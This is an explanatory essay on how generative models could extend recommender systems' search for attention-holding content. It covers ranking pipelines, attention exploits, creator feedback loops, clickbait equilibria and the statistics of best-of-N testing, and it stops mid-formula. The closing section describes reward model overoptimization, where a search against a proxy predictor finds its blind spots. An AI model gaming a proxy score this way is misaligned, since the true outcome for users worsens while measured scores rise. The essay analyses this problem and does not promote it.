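# From selecting content to generating it in the search for attention exploits

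## What changes when content is generated instead of selected?

A recommender system is software that picks and orders existing items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. Recommenders fill the main feeds of TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X, and they place much of the advertising in those feeds. Generative models, which are AI systems that produce text, images and video, can make new items on request, and a few companies have started to combine them with recommenders. If software can hold people's attention by selecting from existing items, software that makes items to order might hold it more strongly.

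### How a recommender works

A large platform has far too many items to examine each one closely on every visit, so the work happens in stages. X (2026) has published code for its For You feed, which makes it a convenient example. When a user opens the feed, the software gathers candidates from two places: recent posts by accounts the user follows, and posts by everybody else. For the second group, a retrieval model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and keeps the posts whose numbers match best. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, blocked authors and anything the user has already seen. A neural network predicts, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, lingering, muting the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

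score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. After a correction that stops one author from filling the feed, the software sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, noted that the January release of the code left out the weights, so outsiders could see what X predicts but not how much a reply counts compared with a like.

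Other platforms do much the same. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), the gathering stage on the YouTube homepage and in Instagram's Explore view uses roughly a smaller version of the ranking model, which takes less compute and so can be applied to many more items.

*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the last step as picking the top K items i from a candidate set by a score f(u, i) for user u. However good f is, the system can only pick items already in the set. Suppose the best clip in the pool would keep a certain viewer watching to the end 52% of the time. A perfect ranking model would find that clip on every visit. A real system often shows something worse, because the gathering stage dropped the best clip or the prediction was off. Better ranking can raise the completion rate to at most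 52%.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *NextAds*, a proposal for personalized video advertising, use this ceiling to define the difference between selection and generation. Selection looks for the best video in a finite pool. Generation looks for the best video in the whole space of videos that anyone could make for the product. The pool is part of that space, so

best score in the pool ≤ best score in the whole space.

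The inequality always holds, but it allows the two sides to be equal and doesn't show how to find a better video if one exists.

### What counts as an attention exploit

An attention exploit is a feature of content that draws or holds attention more than the viewer would endorse on reflection. A gripping documentary can keep people up late without meeting this definition, because most of them don't regret staying up.

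Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a model that makes the distinction exact. Each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each one. Time spent elsewhere would be worth W per item. The impulsive self does no weighing up: with probability p an item hooks it, and the user moves on to the next item without making any decision at all. On average, then, the reflective self gets what it came for over 1/(1 − q) items, and the impulsive self tacks on another p/(1 − p) items that are worth nothing to it. The net value of a session is

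(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

In a made-up example with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the average session with no impulsive pull (p = 0) is 10 items long and worth 5 to the user. Raising p to 0.8 lengthens the session to 14 items but lowers its value to 1. If p stays at zero and the content is rewarding for longer (q of about 0.93), the session also reaches 14 items but is worth 7. A platform that logs session length records 14 in both cases. At p = 0.9, the session would run to 19 items at a value of −4, so a user who foresees this stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for heavy users who suddenly quit.

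An attention exploit raises p, while content that is merely engaging raises q or v. Much content does both, and Kleinberg and colleagues warn against assuming that anything with impulsive appeal is bad for the viewer.

There is decent evidence that what people engage with in real feeds can differ from what they endorse. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter, users only slightly preferred the tweets that engagement ranking chose for them over a chronological timeline, and they were less likely to prefer its political picks. Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found something similar after Twitter became X. They surveyed 715 users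 about their personal values and compared each person's For You feed with their feed of followed accounts. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values, as Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) recounts. This suggests exploitation but doesn't prove it, since some people read their opponents on purpose and are glad they did.

Most experiments on generated content measure clicks or changes in stated attitudes, but not whether viewers would endorse the time they spent. If a generated ad wins more clicks, that is evidence that generation makes the search stronger, but the click count can't show whether the extra clicks came from an exploit or from a better ad.

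### Karpathy's argument

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, made the case for generation in 2025, when Google's video model Veo 3 was new. The newsletter essay *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes him at length.

Karpathy starts with the existing system, which he treats as one optimizer with two parts. Human creators learn what people like, and ranking software learns which video to show to whom. The videos are expensive and finite in number. He calls the combination "a very, very poor optimizer", but grants that it can't be hopeless, since people are already addicted to TikTok.

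His next premise is that a neural network generates the video and that this process is differentiable. For each of the model's parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it, one can calculate how a tiny change would alter the video, and so which way to adjust that parameter. Gradient descent repeats these small adjustments many times. Nobody can calculate which small change to a human creator, such as a director, would add the most watch time.

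He concludes that a platform can optimize the video directly for whatever it measures, such as engagement, pupil dilation or ad conversions. He expects the result to be a significantly more powerful optimizer than anything so far.

To calculate how a parameter affects watch time, one multiplies how the parameter changes the video by how a change in the video changes watch time. The first can be computed from the video model, but the second depends on a viewer's response, which can't be differentiated. A platform has to substitute a reward model, trained to predict how well an item will score, and follow its gradient instead. "Directly" is therefore too strong, because the search optimizes predicted engagement. Gradient methods have also run into trouble on video in practice.

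Karpathy also makes a weaker claim that doesn't depend on viewers being differentiable. He suggests that people or AIs could keep revising the prompts while the video model's parameters stay fixed, and that this alone "may be a strong enough optimizer". This method needs no gradients, only a model that can produce varied items, a way of scoring them, and enough time for repeated revisions.

The newsletter goes much further than Karpathy, describing teenagers who watch for 12 hours a day instead of 3 and content that is 10 or 100 times as addictive. It gives no measurements to support these figures.

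### The steps from selection to generation

Several arrangements already in use fall between a ranked feed and a video made for one person. They differ in how much of the item a machine makes and in who or what chooses it.

Choosing among thumbnails is the smallest step away from plain ranking. YouTube lets a creator upload up to three thumbnails for one video, shows them to different viewers and compares the watch time that follows. The search space, the set of items the search could return, has at most three members.

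Recombining the parts of an ad produces more versions without new footage. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) describes how marketers can use Meta's Ads Creative Studio to make different versions of the same video by changing the audio, clip length, captions or end scene. Four soundtracks, three lengths, five captions and four endings would give 240 versions from sixteen choices, all using the same underlying footage.

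In the next arrangement, a model writes the variants and an advertiser picks among them. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported new text generation and testing tools from Meta in June. A day later, *Meta outlines best practices for AI-generated multimedia ads* (Hutchinson, 2026) described tools that generate multiple versions of an ad to find the best fit. The search space now includes anything the model might write, but in practice the search is limited by how many variants the advertiser tests.

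The most extreme version generates a separate item for each viewer. Xu and colleagues describe how this would work for ads. One AI agent plans a video around a single user's profile, another produces it, a third checks it, and a fourth revises it based on the user's reaction, so that the next ad can continue from the last one. Their demonstrations used public datasets and a few simulated users, not a live feed.

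The closest system in production is at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on its advertising platform, which serves over 400 million users. One model predicts a user's interests as a string of codes, some for subject matter and some for style. A second model turns the codes into shot-by-shot instructions, adding product details if there is a product to sell. Three agents built on one shared language model then plan the visuals, sound and effects. In the paper's worked example, a woman between 25 and 34 who is interested in baby care and value-oriented shopping gets an ad made around those interests.

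The codes are fine enough, in principle, to give every user a private video, since four levels of 8,192 values each make about 4.5 quadrillion combinations for subject matter alone. But predicting the codes takes about 100 milliseconds and making the video takes about 180 seconds, so Kuaishou makes videos in the background and stores them by code. If a stored video matches the predicted codes, the user sees it, as does everyone else with the same codes. If nothing matches on subject matter, the user sees the closest stored video, and the missing one joins the production queue. Kuaishou therefore still selects from a pool when it serves a video, but it now expands that pool by making videos that users were predicted to want and that it didn't have.

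### Two meanings of "generative recommender"

The term "generative recommendation" causes a lot of confusion. Hou and colleagues apply it to any use of generative models in recommending, whether to make up training data, choose items or create new content. Engineers often mean only choosing items. *A Reproducibility Study of Cold-Start Recommendation in Generative Recommenders* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which each item has an identifier made of a few tokens. The model generates the identifier of the next item to show, one token at a time, much as a chatbot writes a sentence. Someone else still has to create the item itself, and a constraint on the output typically blocks any string that doesn't belong to an existing item.

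Like any other recommender, such a system can do no better than the best item in its pool, and it may have trouble recommending some of the items there. Across datasets of toys, short videos and games, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply on items absent from the training data and that larger models helped only a little.

This distinction matters when interpreting Kuaishou's results. The company's baseline was a generative recommender that chose existing videos, and it had already raised ad revenue by 3.5% over an older ranking system. The full system, with generated videos, beat that baseline by 1.87%, and Cheng and colleagues credit the generated videos for the gain. But an intermediate version, which used the new interest codes and still picked existing videos, beat the baseline by 0.90%. The full system's lead over that version was about 0.96%, which includes the effect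 of both generation and the reward training introduced with it. One percent is a lot of money for a large advertising business, but it falls far short of making TikTok look tame.

### What the argument needs

Generation can strengthen the search only if better items exist outside the pool. How much better they can be depends on how many items in the pool already closely match a given viewer's tastes. Cheng and colleagues argue that even a big platform's stock of videos doesn't cover niche interests. That is plausible, but a short-video app has an enormous stock, and its creators keep adding to it in response to what gets watched. An advertiser usually has only a handful of professionally made videos for each product. Generation should therefore have the most room for improvement in advertising, which probably helps explain why the first deployed system is used to sell things.

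A search also has to be able to find the better items. The space of possible videos is vast, but each model covers it unevenly, and Xu and colleagues list a lack of creative diversity among the weaknesses of the existing models they tested. A generator that keeps producing near-copies of one ad searches only a small part of that space, however many it makes. Kuaishou's training procedure samples several candidate outputs, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, instead of using Karpathy's gradient through the video. This puts it somewhere between his strong claim and his weak one.

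The feedback also has to be good enough to guide the generator. Clicks and purchases are sparse and arrive late, so Cheng and colleagues supplement them with predictions from Kuaishou's existing ranking models. Those models learned from videos already on the platform, but the generator is meant to produce new ones. If a ranking model overrates a video in a fixed pool, the result is only a bad recommendation, but a generator trained against the same model can drift toward whatever the model overrates and make more of it. Even accurate feedback of this kind would not separate p from q. If sessions went from 10 items to 14, the logs would look the same whether the search had found better documentaries or better hooks.

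## How do creators and recommenders search together?

The pool that a recommender picks from changes every day, partly in response to the recommender. Video creators track how their videos perform, make more of what did well and drop what didn't, so next month's pool holds more of what the ranking favored this month. Karpathy called the combination of creators and ranking software a very poor optimizer. How much generation adds depends on how poor that optimizer is, because generation adds only what this older search would have missed.

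### One turn of the loop

The loop is easy to see in micro-dramas, serials with episodes of one to three minutes that have a large audience in China. For *Audience in the Loop*, Cao, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people who work on them. A team posts episodes on an app such as Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, whose recommender distributes them. The writers read the comments, follow the reposts and look at the memes viewers make from particular scenes. They then rework the plot, the pacing or a relationship between two characters in upcoming episodes. Reposts and tags are a better guide than likes, according to Cao and colleagues. Viewers have to recognize a character within seconds, so writers often use stock types.

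Other creators may work more slowly, but they go through the same steps. First they vary their work, with a new topic, a shorter opening or a different face on the thumbnail. The recommender then divides up the views, often by trying a new video on a small audience. Zou and Xu (2026), who work in video production, give illustrative figures in *After One-Click Video*: 100 viewers at first, about 500 if the video does better than average for its kind, and more in later rounds. A video that fails a round doesn't go on to the next. Creators then read the results. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) points out that popular YouTube creators can see who watched, where those viewers came from and how competitors are doing. Finally, creators copy what did well, in their own work or other people's, and drop what didn't.

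YouTube has built one turn of this loop into its software with its thumbnail tests. Creators used them more than 15 million times between 2023 and September 2025, according to *Transform your creative journey with the latest YouTube Studio updates* (Hanif, 2025). YouTube has since let creators worldwide test titles the same way, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Title A/B Testing Rolls Out Globally To Creators*. The news site Upworthy ran similar tests on its headlines a decade earlier.

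### A slow kind of evolution

Like natural selection, the loop needs variation, a filter, and some way to pass on whatever gets through. Nobody has to know why a video worked or calculate a gradient. Creators have some advantages over genes. They vary their work based on ideas about why the last video flopped, rather than at random, and someone who runs a cooking channel can copy an opening from a gaming channel in an afternoon.

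The search is still slow. According to YouTube's help page *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, a test takes from a few days to two weeks. Someone who ran two-week tests back to back for a year would complete 26, each comparing at most three versions. Many would end without a winner, which is normal according to the help page, and tests of similar versions take longer. The tool doesn't work on Shorts, YouTube's closest equivalent to TikTok.

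Small audiences make the feedback noisy. Suppose viewers finish one clip 35% of the time and another 30%. If each clip gets 100 viewers, the better one fails to come out ahead in about a quarter of trials. With ten viewers each, it fails about half the time. Creators who learn from such figures can easily draw wrong conclusions about the ranking. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) reviews research in which some creators thought that recommenders favor provocative content and adjusted their work to suit, which changes the pool of content whether or not they were right.

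Production time limits how many attempts creators can make. Zou and Xu report that Zou's team used to spend five days on a five-minute science video, which allows about 50 attempts in a working year. Creators' tastes and scruples also limit what they try. Someone may know that an angrier headline would get more views and still refuse to write it. Human creators therefore explore such options less, although a less scrupulous competitor may try them.

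### What feedback does to people's posts

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested whether feedback changes what people post. They trained a classifier to recognize moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. When a user's outrage received twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. This estimate adjusts for the user's followers, tweeting frequency and feedback on other tweets. The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for a long time and in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common.

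Tweet histories can't show that the likes caused the change, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 people each. On a simulated Twitter, participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged political tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes each choice earned. When outrage earned more likes, they chose it increasingly often. In the second experiment, one group earned more likes for neutral tweets and gradually shifted toward them. The experiments establish that people can quickly learn what a feed rewards. But participants had an incentive to collect likes and picked from ready-made tweets, so the results give little evidence of how strong the pull is in ordinary life, where the estimated daily effect was small.

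Professional creators probably respond more strongly, because their income depends on views. Hron and colleagues explain that it is hard to measure how creators respond to a ranking change, because a platform can't easily put them into separate test groups without hiding each group's work from part of the audience, and because creators take time to adapt. The remaining evidence comes from episodes such as Facebook's 2018 feed update, after which BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that the update was boosting junk and divisive posts. Platforms treat feedback to creators as something they can steer. *Feedback Shaping* (2021), which uses LinkedIn and Instagram as examples, proposes changing the feed ranking so that creators get more effective feedback and create more.

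A simulation avoids both of the problems that Hron and colleagues describe, but is less realistic. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, had one language model rank documents and identified the features that set the top 10% apart. A second model then rewrote some of the remaining documents toward those features. After 20 rounds, the rank correlation between a document's closeness to the winning profile and its quality had fallen in all six subject areas, by 0.068 on average. In three areas, Gao and colleagues also tried rewriting toward random features, and the correlation fell much less or not at all. Imitating the winners thus made resemblance to them a worse guide to quality, even though the ranking model stayed the same throughout and average quality hardly changed in several areas.

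### Where the competition settles

Game theorists skip the loop's daily steps and work out where it could end. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no creator can gain by changing only their own choice.

In the model by Hron and colleagues, creators compete for exposure and nothing else. Each user c and each item s is a list of numbers, and the score c·s is higher the better they match. With a temperature τ above zero, user c sees item i with probability

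P(c sees i) = exp(c·sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(c·sⱼ / τ).

The temperature τ sets how widely the recommender spreads views beyond the best match. A recommender that explores, showing items it is unsure about in order to learn, has a higher τ. If a niche video scores 0.9 for a viewer and a generic one scores 0.5, the viewer sees the niche video 98% of the time at τ = 0.1 but only 60% of the time at τ = 1. The niche creator therefore has much less reason to serve this viewer at the higher temperature.

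Hron and colleagues proved that with enough exploration, it is close to an equilibrium for every creator to aim at the average user, although one might expect exploration to help unusual content. Low exploration encourages creators to find a niche and defend it. In simulations using film ratings and music data, creators bunched together at τ = 1. The model assumes that creators know everything, can place an item exactly where they like and have no production costs, while the audience and recommender stay fixed. Even under these assumptions, some cases have no equilibrium in which each creator sticks to a single item, so creators could keep changing their items in response to one another indefinitely.

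*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) adds a production cost. Each item is a vector p, whose direction is its genre and whose length ‖p‖ is its quality. A creator chooses both, at a cost of ‖p‖^β, and each user sees only the best match. Whether creators specialize depends on how much users differ and how steeply costs rise, but not on the number of creators. Suppose there are two users with nothing in common and ‖p‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. If β is 2 or less, there is an equilibrium in which all creators choose the same compromise genre. If β is above 2, creators spread across genres. They make no profit when they all share one genre, but they can when they spread out, because each genre then has less competition.

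In these two models, a higher score always means a better match, so neither can represent an attention exploit. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) represents one by letting creators put effort into both quality, which viewers like, and clickbait, which viewers dislike but which also raises engagement. In one version of the model, quality and clickbait are rescaled forms of q and p, the quantities Kleinberg and colleagues used to separate rewarding content from content that hooks the impulsive self.

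### Two creators and one viewer

Here is a small case of that model, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Two creators each make one video for the same viewer.

engagement = quality + clickbait

value to the viewer = 1 + quality − clickbait

cost to the creator = quality

Creators lose nothing by adding clickbait and gain 1 from each view. The viewer skips any video with a value below zero. The platform shows the video with the higher engagement among those the viewer would accept.

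Because clickbait costs nothing, each creator adds as much as the viewer will tolerate, which is 1 + quality. Neither creator can settle on a fixed quality, because if one always chose 0.5, the other could win every time with 0.51. In equilibrium, each picks a quality uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Every choice gives an expected profit of zero. For example, a creator who picks 0.7 pays 0.7 and wins 70% of the time. The viewer sees the better of the two draws, which has an average quality of 2/3.

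Creators would behave differently if the platform ranked by quality alone or picked a video at random:

| Ranking rule | Average quality | Average clickbait | Engagement | Value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Creators work just as hard on quality under engagement ranking as under quality ranking, but the clickbait cancels the whole benefit to the viewer, who would do better with a random choice between two videos made with no effort. Immorlica and colleagues proved that engagement ranking is worse for viewers than random choice whenever all viewers tolerate clickbait equally and would get some value from a no-effort video. When viewers differ in their tolerance, either method can be better.

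The model also predicts that quality and clickbait rise together, since a better video can carry more clickbait before the viewer leaves. Immorlica and colleagues tested this with a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, using anger as a measure of clickbait and the number of likes as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets had more likes, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feeds. Likes are also a form of engagement, so they are a doubtful measure of quality.

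Making clickbait harder to produce doesn't necessarily improve quality. If each unit of clickbait takes 0.1 units of effort in the example, the average quality shown falls from 0.67 to about 0.52, because creators put part of their effort into clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues take this as an argument for publishing ranking formulas, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them.

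A platform could instead refuse to show anything below a minimum quality. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) analyzes such rules and finds that a platform can show some viewers content that isn't worth their attention, because the extra views give creators a reason to make better content for everyone else.

In this example, two people competing for views are enough to use up all the value the viewer would otherwise have got, even without a generator. The value stops at zero only because the viewer can judge each video in advance and skip it. If the viewer is impulsive, a stronger search could push the value below zero.

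### When creators get generative tools

In the autumn of 2026, people began asking language models to write programs that draw explainer videos frame by frame. Zou and Xu report that Zou's team used to make one video every five days and now makes three to five a day with these tools. Zou checks each one in person. Without the checks, the team could make twenty a day, about 100 times the old rate, so one person's standards still limit output to a quarter or less of what the tools allow.

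Platforms are adding their own tools. According to Hanif, YouTube's Inspiration tab offers nine video ideas for every prompt and uses audience behavior to explain why an idea might work. TikTok's Symphony Assistant drafts and refines scripts, and *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) notes that such tools make it easier to adapt to a trend. The platform's data can now guide variation as well as selection, but a person still picks the idea and decides whether to publish.

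A creator may have reasons to hold back. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model creators who save on production costs by using AI but whose viewers value a video less once it is labeled as AI-made, so each creator weighs the saving against the loss in value. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) assumes that content made with no effort is impersonal and that creators must put in work to make it fit their own vision. Under either set of assumptions, AI makes each attempt easier, but not every attempt is worth publishing.

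Cheaper production raises both quality and clickbait in the two-creator example. If quality costs half as much, creators compete over quality levels from 0 to 2. The average quality shown doubles to 1.33 and the average clickbait rises to 2.33, so the viewer's net benefit is still zero. In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, dividing all creators' costs by four with β = 3 raises quality by about 59% but adds no new genres, because the competition is the same on a larger scale. The model omits the fixed cost of making a video, which in practice keeps many small audiences unserved.

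Faster production doesn't add viewers to test the videos. Six providers' published counts already total about 6.2 billion AI-made videos a year, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). If a platform splits a fixed number of trial views among new videos and the supply grows tenfold, each video gets a tenth as many. Zou and Xu simulated three rounds of trials in which 5% of new videos were initially good. When mediocre videos tripled the supply, almost everything that reached the top was still good. At ten times the supply, the good share at the top was about 12%, and at a hundred times, about 0.1%. When the supply was tripled instead with videos made to just pass the trials, the good share fell to about 7%.

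The parameters are illustrative, and the simulation exaggerates the problem by making trial views the only source of information. Real recommenders can also predict how a new video will do from its content and its creator's record. Zou and Xu reply that software can filter out bad videos but can't judge whether a video expresses something well. Even so, they are right that once videos are cheap to make, viewers' time limits the search for anybody who tests videos on people, including a platform with its own generator.

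### How much creators already capture

For tastes that millions of people share, creators probably already provide most of what generation could add today. Many creators compete for the same audience, the rewards are large, and there are enough views to detect small differences between videos. Kuaishou's gain of about 1% from generation over picking existing videos is consistent with this, but it comes from one early system on one advertising platform. Nobody has compared the two kinds of search directly over months, with creators free to adapt.

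Creators capture much less when audiences are small. Suppose a platform pays $1 per thousand views. A video that costs $200 to make needs 200,000 views to break even, while one that costs $2 needs 2,000. Generative tools should therefore let creators serve many groups that used to be too small. But a video for a single viewer would earn a tenth of a cent, which doesn't cover a minute of the creator's time. The potential gain from a generator that runs without a person at each step is largest for such tiny audiences, though it can't learn much from one viewer's responses and has to rely on what similar people watched.

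Creators also have scruples that stop them from making some content they could make. A generator has no such limits unless its builders add them, so it may find attention exploits that few creators were willing to try. These exploits could do viewers a lot of harm for a small gain in engagement.

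## How much can a larger search gain?

A model can write a thousand headlines in the time a person takes to write five. The gain from the larger search depends on how much headlines differ, how many it covers, and how accurately it identifies the best one.

### The best of N

Suppose the quality of variants, the different versions of a headline or ad, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. About two thirds of variants then lie within σ of the mean. If a search draws N variants at random and can see the exact quality of each, the expected quality of the best is

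μ + σ × e(N),

where e(N) depends only on the number of draws. For large N it grows roughly as √(2 ln N), though this shortcut is too high at the sizes that matter here.

| Variants (N) | e(N) | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |

Going from 10 variants to 100 adds 0.97σ, the next tenfold increase adds 0.73σ, and the one after that adds 0.61σ. The spread of the variants matters much more than their number, because σ multiplies the whole gain. Doubling σ with ten variants gains as much as drawing nearly 600 with σ unchanged. If a model writes a thousand headlines that are mostly paraphrases of each other, with a quarter of the usual spread, the best of them is 0.81σ above the mean, slightly below the best of three ordinary headlines.

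A larger search gains more if extreme variants are more common than a bell curve allows. In a heavy-tailed distribution with the same σ (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the best of 100 variants is about 3.6σ above the mean and the best of 1,000 about 8σ, so searching ten times as many more than doubles the gain. When a few variants do far better than the rest, it is worth testing many, even briefly. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) summarizes earlier work that reached the same conclusion about A/B tests, which randomly assign people to different versions. That work found that firms should test many ideas on small samples when the distribution has heavy tails.

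### Testing on real viewers

Nobody sees the exact quality of a headline. A publisher sees its click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times people were shown it, and a small test measures CTR badly. If p is the true rate and n the number of impressions (times shown), the standard error of the measurement is

s = √(p(1 − p)/n).

When the publisher picks the variant with the highest measured CTR, the expected true gain over an average variant is

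σ × e(N) × σ/√(σ² + s²).

The last factor is 1 for a perfect test and falls toward 0 as noise swamps the real differences.

Suppose the mean CTR is 1.5%, the true spread is 0.25 percentage points, and the publisher divides 100,000 impressions equally among the variants. The last four columns are in percentage points.

| Variants | Impressions each | Standard error | Gain if CTRs were known | Gain from the test | Winner's measured lead |
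|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 3,333 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 4.02 |

The gain peaks at around 30 variants. With 100, the publisher does slightly worse than with ten, and with 1,000 it loses more than half the gain. The last row is a rough estimate, because a variant with 100 impressions gets one or two clicks, too few for the normal approximation to be accurate.

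The publisher might not notice the problem, because the winner's measured CTR rises as the test gets worse. With 100 variants, the winner's measured CTR is about 2.65%, but its true CTR averages 1.84%. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) sets out the standard correction, which multiplies each measured lead by σ²/(σ² + s²), here about 0.3. The correction assumes that all the variants come from one distribution, which would be doubtful for a mixture of human-written and machine-written headlines.

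Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, found the same rise and fall in simulations of picking a single winner using a fixed pool of test users. For Netflix's own testing, where the company can adopt every change that works, they recommended far more tests than Netflix ran, as long as tests cost nothing. That advice doesn't apply to a headline slot, which has room for only one winner.

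Yahoo's front page worked much like the example. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach* (2019) describes how Yahoo showed each title to an equal share of test users, then showed everyone else the title with the most clicks. With this method, many people see weak titles during the test. A bandit algorithm instead moves traffic toward the leading titles as results come in. It uses fewer impressions on weak titles, so it can test more titles, but it still has to show each one to somebody.

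More variants help if the audience grows with them. With 10,000 impressions for each variant, testing 100 variants gains 0.56 points, compared with 0.35 for ten. Testing 100 takes a million impressions, which a big platform can spare for a popular item but a local newspaper can't.

### Replacing viewers with a predictor

A model that predicts CTR can score any number of variants without showing them to anybody. If its predictions have a correlation ρ with the true CTRs, picking the top-scoring variant gains σ × ρ × e(N). The same formula applies to a live test. In the example, the test's ρ is 0.90 with ten variants but only 0.20 with 1,000, because each variant gets far fewer impressions.

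A mediocre predictor can therefore beat a live test. With ρ = 0.5, choosing the headline with the highest prediction out of 1,000 gains 0.41 points, slightly more than the best live test in the table. Combining the two gains more, about 0.64 points if the predictor cuts 3,000 headlines to 30 and the publisher tests those on 100,000 impressions.

Researchers are working on both uses. *LOLA* (2024) combines a language model with live learning for content experiments. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) studies when a language model calibrated on human results can replace a test, using past headline experiments as the benchmark. If the model is good enough, its errors replace viewers' time as the main limit on the search.

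### Three ways for a generator to win

So far the generator has only supplied more draws. It could also produce better variants on average, which helps even without testing. If its average headline is 0.1 points better, the expected gain from the first draw is 0.1 points.

But a higher average often comes with less variety, which can cancel the benefit. Suppose the improved generator has half the usual spread. With ten variants and 100,000 impressions, its winner is 0.24 points above the old average, while the old generator's winner is 0.35 points above it. A smaller spread reduces the gain from searching because the best variants are closer to the average and the same amount of noise makes them harder to identify. Sudijono and colleagues likewise suggest that a company that can't raise the average quality of its ideas should try to make them more diverse.

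The third way is directed search, in which the generator uses the results of one round to decide what to make next. The earlier formulas describe draws from a fixed distribution, but directed search shifts the distribution. For example, a publisher could split its 100,000 impressions across five rounds of ten variants, basing each new batch on the last winner. If each batch is centered on that winner's true quality and has the full spread, the final gain is about 1.2 points, compared with 0.38 points from testing all 50 variants at once.

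That assumes a new variation is as likely to improve on the winner as to spoil it, which can't stay true for long. If variations keep only half of the winner's advantage on average, five rounds gain about 0.5 points and further rounds add almost nothing. The case for a much stronger optimizer rests mostly on directed search, such as Karpathy's proposal to revise prompts repeatedly, or training a generator against a reward model built from ad results. A lot therefore depends on how much of a winner's advantage its variations keep.

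### When the search outruns the predictor

The simplest way to optimize against a predictor is best-of-n sampling: generate n outputs and keep the one with the highest predicted score. To measure how far this moves a generator from its normal behavior, engineers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average logarithm of how much more likely an output becomes once the selection is in place. For best-of-n, the usual formula is

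KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation ranks all possible outputs from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. A single random output is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the best of n lands at position u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The formula above is the average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) over the best output's possible positions. With natural logarithms, it gives 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. By this measure, picking the best of 1,000 outputs changes the output distribution fairly little, which fits the slow growth of e(N).

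The formula assumes that outputs never tie, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) showed that it can greatly overestimate the divergence when they do. If a generator has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however many samples one draws. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) therefore gives the formula as an upper bound.

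None of this depends on whether the predictor is right. If its errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality, a larger search always helps, though by less than the predicted scores suggest. Real predictors also have blind spots, and a large enough search will find them. Suppose that one headline in 1,000 contains a garbled phrase that the predictor rates above everything else, and that the phrase lowers the true CTR by 0.5 points. For ordinary headlines, ρ is still 0.5. With ten samples, a garbled headline turns up only 1% of the time, and the average gain is 0.19 points. With 100 samples, the average gain is 0.24 points. With 1,000 samples, a garbled headline turns up 63% of the time and wins whenever it does, so the average result is 0.17 points worse than not searching. With 10,000 samples, a garbled headline is nearly certain to win, even though the predicted score is at its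 highest.

This is overoptimization: pushing up a predicted score until the true score falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it in language models. A "gold" reward model played the part of the human judges, and proxy reward models learned to imitate it. As best-of-n sampling pushed harder on a proxy, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √KL,

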